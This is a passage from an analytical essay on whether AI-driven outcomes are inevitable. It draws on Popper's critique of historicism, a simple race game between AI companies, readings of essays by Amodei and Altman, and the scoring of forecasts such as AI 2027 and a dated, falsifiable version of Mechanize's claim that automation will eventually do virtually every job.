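Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, goes further, saying that projecting social data forward gives a true prediction only if the future is exactly like the past. His example is software that tried to predict the location of crimes as if they were earthquakes, and in some cases got fewer than 1 per cent right. But his condition is too strict, since life insurers predict next year's deaths well enough to stay in business, although no two years are the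 same. Insurers forecast a short way ahead and correct their tables as they go, whereas a forecast of an end state has to hold through every change in conditions until then.

### The argument from future knowledge

Popper admitted that these points showed historicism to be a poor method but did not refute it. In the book's preface, he added an argument that he thought did refute it.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
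2. No scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no science of history that predicts the future as physics does.
5. Historicists aim at such a science, so their project fails.

People who think technology drives history can hardly deny the first premise. The second rests on the idea that we cannot know today what we will only discover tomorrow. For example, an engineer who fully described the transistor in 1900 would have invented it then. Popper thought the same limit applied to computers, because a computer that predicted its own future results would already have produced them.

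The step to the third line is weaker, because an unforeseen discovery upsets a forecast only if it affects the thing forecast. Anyone in 1950 could have predicted that most people in Britain would still speak English in 2000, even though nobody could have described the computers they would use. Popper accepted this, saying that his argument left room for economists to predict what would happen under stated conditions, and ruled out only forecasts of developments that new knowledge could influence. His argument applies especially to forecasts about the final state of technology, because technology depends on knowledge more directly than almost anything else in history.

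One reply is that we can know some limits on future technology without knowing what will be invented. Light takes about 18 thousandths of a second to get from London to New York, even on a straight line through the Earth. Unless relativity is wrong, no future device will send a message faster. Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase information is similar. Amodei reasons in a similar way about biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on the good that powerful AI could do. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others. He can argue this without knowing what the experiments will find. Limits like these rule out some outcomes, but they don't show that anyone will get close to the limits.

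Selection can support a more positive forecast. If doctors give millions of patients the same antibiotic, a biologist can predict that resistant bacteria will spread without knowing which mutation will protect them. Land and Mechanize could say they are making the same kind of prediction about competition. But the biologist's forecast holds only if doctors keep using the drug in the same way, so it is a conditional prediction, which Popper allowed. To make their own forecast unconditional, Land and Mechanize must also show that competition will continue, and future knowledge could affect whether it does. For example, a cheap way to detect hidden data centres could make a treaty on AI enforceable, much as satellites helped governments count each other's missiles.

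### What believers and sceptics assume

Fisher and Severini divide participants in the debate about AI into sceptics and "transformationalists", who expect AI to match human abilities and transform society. Strong transformationalists think this is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge took the strong view in 1983, declaring the Singularity inevitable but saying the process leading to it could not yet be predicted. Bostrom took the weak view in 2009, saying the outcome depended on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible.

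The weak view may still depend partly on the strong one. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts got their expectations from the Singularity movement. They note that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. This is a good reason to doubt that the surveys represent expert opinion, though it doesn't show how a more representative group would have answered.

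Sceptics make assumptions too. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, also forecast the distant future but expect slower growth. Fisher and Severini object that Modis sees S-curves everywhere, just as Kurzweil sees exponentials. Internet use in the United States, for example, is now about 92 per cent, well above the ceiling he predicted. Strong sceptics think such long forecasts are hopeless or not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who is close to this position, looked no more than ten years ahead when he estimated AI's effects. He argued that AI has to learn by copying people where there is no good information about the right outcome, and so will not do better than they do. This assumes that nobody will find another way to train AI for such tasks. Popper's second premise counts against that assumption too, because predicting that nobody will discover something is a prediction about future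 knowledge.

According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate must answer three questions that science cannot settle:

- Can anything non-biological be intelligent, and could we tell?
- Over what period is it reasonable to make predictions about technology?
- Will innovation speed up, stay steady or stall?

They are right about the distant future, but evidence can settle more than they allow. If "intelligent" means able to do certain tasks, tests can answer the first question. Tests may not answer it if the word means having real understanding. For the second, we can check how accurate past forecasts were over 5, 10 or 20 years.

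The third question depends on whether new ideas outpace bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up everything that depends on them. Fisher and Severini cite the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to double equally often to keep progress steady. If AI systems take over research, economists will be able to measure whether progress speeds up. Their measurements could settle the question for the coming decade, but not for the next thousand years.

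### When a forecast helps to cause the event

Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a forecast on the event it forecasts. In the Greek story, an oracle predicts that Oedipus will kill his father, so his parents abandon him as a baby. He grows up not knowing who his father is, and kills him in a quarrel.

Fisher and Severini see a similar danger in AI. If governments and companies believe that somebody will inevitably build AI as capable as humans, each has a strong reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if such AI becomes inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

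Whether belief has this power depends on what the competitors stand to gain. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A company that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is more than a half. If both companies expect the same choice from each other, whether racing or holding back, both will make that choice and their expectations will turn out to be correct.

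Now suppose racing alone is worth 4. Racing is then worth 1 + 3*p* on average, which is always more than 3*p*, so both companies race whatever they believe.

Fisher and Severini's warning fits the first case, in which a respected person who calls the race inevitable can help to start it. The race that follows isn't evidence that it was unavoidable. Mechanize's picture of competition fits the second case, in which changing people's expectations is not enough. Someone would have to change the rewards, perhaps through a treaty with inspections and penalties.

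### Inevitability in two essays

The heads of AI companies are well placed to shape such expectations. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Amodei's essay, which runs to about 10,000 words, with *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about 1,000 words by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both date from the autumn of 2024. From a close reading, Barkett concludes that both writers distance themselves from prophecy and then prophesy, present advanced AI as the next step in human history, admit risks without letting them change their conclusions, and make their companies seem indispensable without mentioning commercial interests.

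Barkett thinks this similarity comes partly from the position the two companies occupy, because competitors would normally want to sound different. He acknowledges that he has no evidence of how readers reacted and no comparable company that took another approach. Without such a company, it is hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from the companies' position and how much has other causes. Amodei used to work at OpenAI, for instance, so he and Altman may have drawn similar conclusions from the same research.

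Altman's essay mostly supports Barkett's reading. It describes history as a path from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age. It also says that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Three thousand days would end in December 2032, and 5,000 in June 2038. But the technology writer Siegler quotes the rest of the sentence, "it may take longer, but I’m confident we’ll get there", which means that no missed date could prove Altman wrong.

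Barkett is less convincing when he says that Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" hides the human decisions behind the technology. The full sentence, quoted in *The Intelligence Age*, Lockwood's page of notes on Altman's essay, goes on to say that "we dedicated increasing resources to it".

Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)", and that market forces drive it. He also says that humanity was already tending towards democracy and the rule of law. But he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy, and says that democracy's triumph is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Barkett emphasises the phrase "eternal 1991", meaning a lasting victory for democracy, and reads it as a claim that AI will make democratic values permanent. In the essay, the phrase describes the best result of a strategy that Amodei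 says will be very difficult to carry out.

Barkett sensibly proposes to test whether a caveat has substance by checking whether it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei's caveats about democracy pass this test, since he goes on to describe a struggle that democracies could lose. If we treated every caveat as a subtler kind of prophecy, no essay could be evidence against Barkett's theory.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) also distinguishes between the two essays. Pérez-Urbina examined 14 texts by AI executives and investors. He labelled sentences that expressed or opposed an excessive trust in technology, weighted them, and subtracted one total from the other. Altman's essay was strongly one-sided by this measure. Amodei's belonged to a milder type, "Benign Techno-Optimism", which combines almost utopian hopes with arguments against the idea that technology inevitably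 brings progress. Ten of the 14 texts, however, described a utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress, so the pattern Barkett describes is common among these writers.

The scores depend on labels and weights that Pérez-Urbina chose himself. He also warns that milder optimism might also help companies deflect stronger criticism. Neither study can show whether AI will do what the essays predict, and Barkett says he is not arguing that Altman and Amodei are wrong.

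### The likeness to religion

Amodei writes that it is dangerous to see practical technological goals in "essentially religious terms". Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and others had done this. He compared their books with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel out of place in the present world, expect a perfect new one, and need new bodies to live in it, though the newer books replace bodily resurrection with uploading the mind to a computer.

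The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who lost the Christian faith she grew up with, recognised its promises in Kurzweil's writing. Fisher and Severini credit her with showing strong resemblances, and possibly a direct historical link, between the Singularity movement and Teilhard. Kurzweil has gone along with the religious comparison, answering "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

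The forecasts do resemble prophecy, but that doesn't make them false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some scientists distrusted the idea because it sounded like the Creation, but later evidence supported an expanding universe that began hot and dense. The evidence against Tipler's theory comes from measurements such as the Higgs particle's mass, not from his calling the Omega Point God. Some resemblances are also easy to find, since anyone who predicts a great change will describe the world before and after it.

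Comparing these arguments to prophecy is useful mainly as a reason to check the evidence more carefully. If a forecast promises what people have always longed for, they may believe it on weak grounds. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, hopes to live until medicine can keep him alive indefinitely, so he has a motive for expecting it soon. But the test of his dates is progress in medicine, which could show that he is right.

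### Forecasts that can be scored

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Because it included dates and numbers, they could check it against events. In early 2026 they reported that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months.

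They graded their own predictions, and only those for 2025, before the scenario's most dramatic events. They still learned that they had predicted faster progress than occurred, and by roughly how much, so they could adjust their later forecasts.

Other forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts' median answer was 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters' was 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

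A common way to score such answers is to square the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible. The experts' answer scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, while an answer of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. One question proves little, because events with a probability of 8.6 per cent should happen about one time in 12. But the institute found that both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests.

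Doing well on questions like these would not qualify anyone to forecast how history ends, because forecasts are scored against events that have already happened, and nobody has observed a civilisation reach its final state.

### Giving an end state a date

Mechanize's claim that AI will eventually do virtually every job, whatever anyone chooses, cannot be scored as it stands. However many people still have jobs in 2050 or 2150, its defenders can say that "eventually" has not arrived. A version that could fail might read:

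By the end of 2040, fewer than 40 per cent of Americans aged 25 to 54 will have paid work, and output per person will be higher than in 2026, unless a law keeps AI out of most jobs.

About 80 per cent of that age group has paid work now. The condition on output rules out an ordinary depression, in which people lose their jobs and the country becomes poorer. A rival hypothesis is that AI will change most jobs but people will keep finding new ones, so employment stays near its present level.

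Suppose the forecast has a 60 per cent chance of coming true if Mechanize is right about the pace and extent of automation, and a 5 per cent chance if the rival hypothesis is right. Someone who starts equally confident in the two should become about 92 per cent confident in Mechanize's hypothesis if the forecast comes true, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05) is about 0.92. If the forecast fails, that confidence should fall to about 30 per cent.

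The forecast leaves out much of the original claim. The outcome is no longer inevitable, since even its supporters give it only a 60 per cent chance, and it now depends on what people choose, since a law could prevent it. It is also no longer an end state, because employment could fall below 40 per cent in 2040 and recover by 2060. And because the forecast counts people with jobs rather than jobs that machines could do, it would fail if a rich country paid people to keep working, even if machines could replace them all.

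Barnett and colleagues could reasonably object that 2040 is too soon or that employment is the wrong measure. They could choose a later date or a better measure, as long as they did so before seeing the result. But even if the revised prediction came true, it would not show that automation had been inevitable or that anyone should have sped it up.
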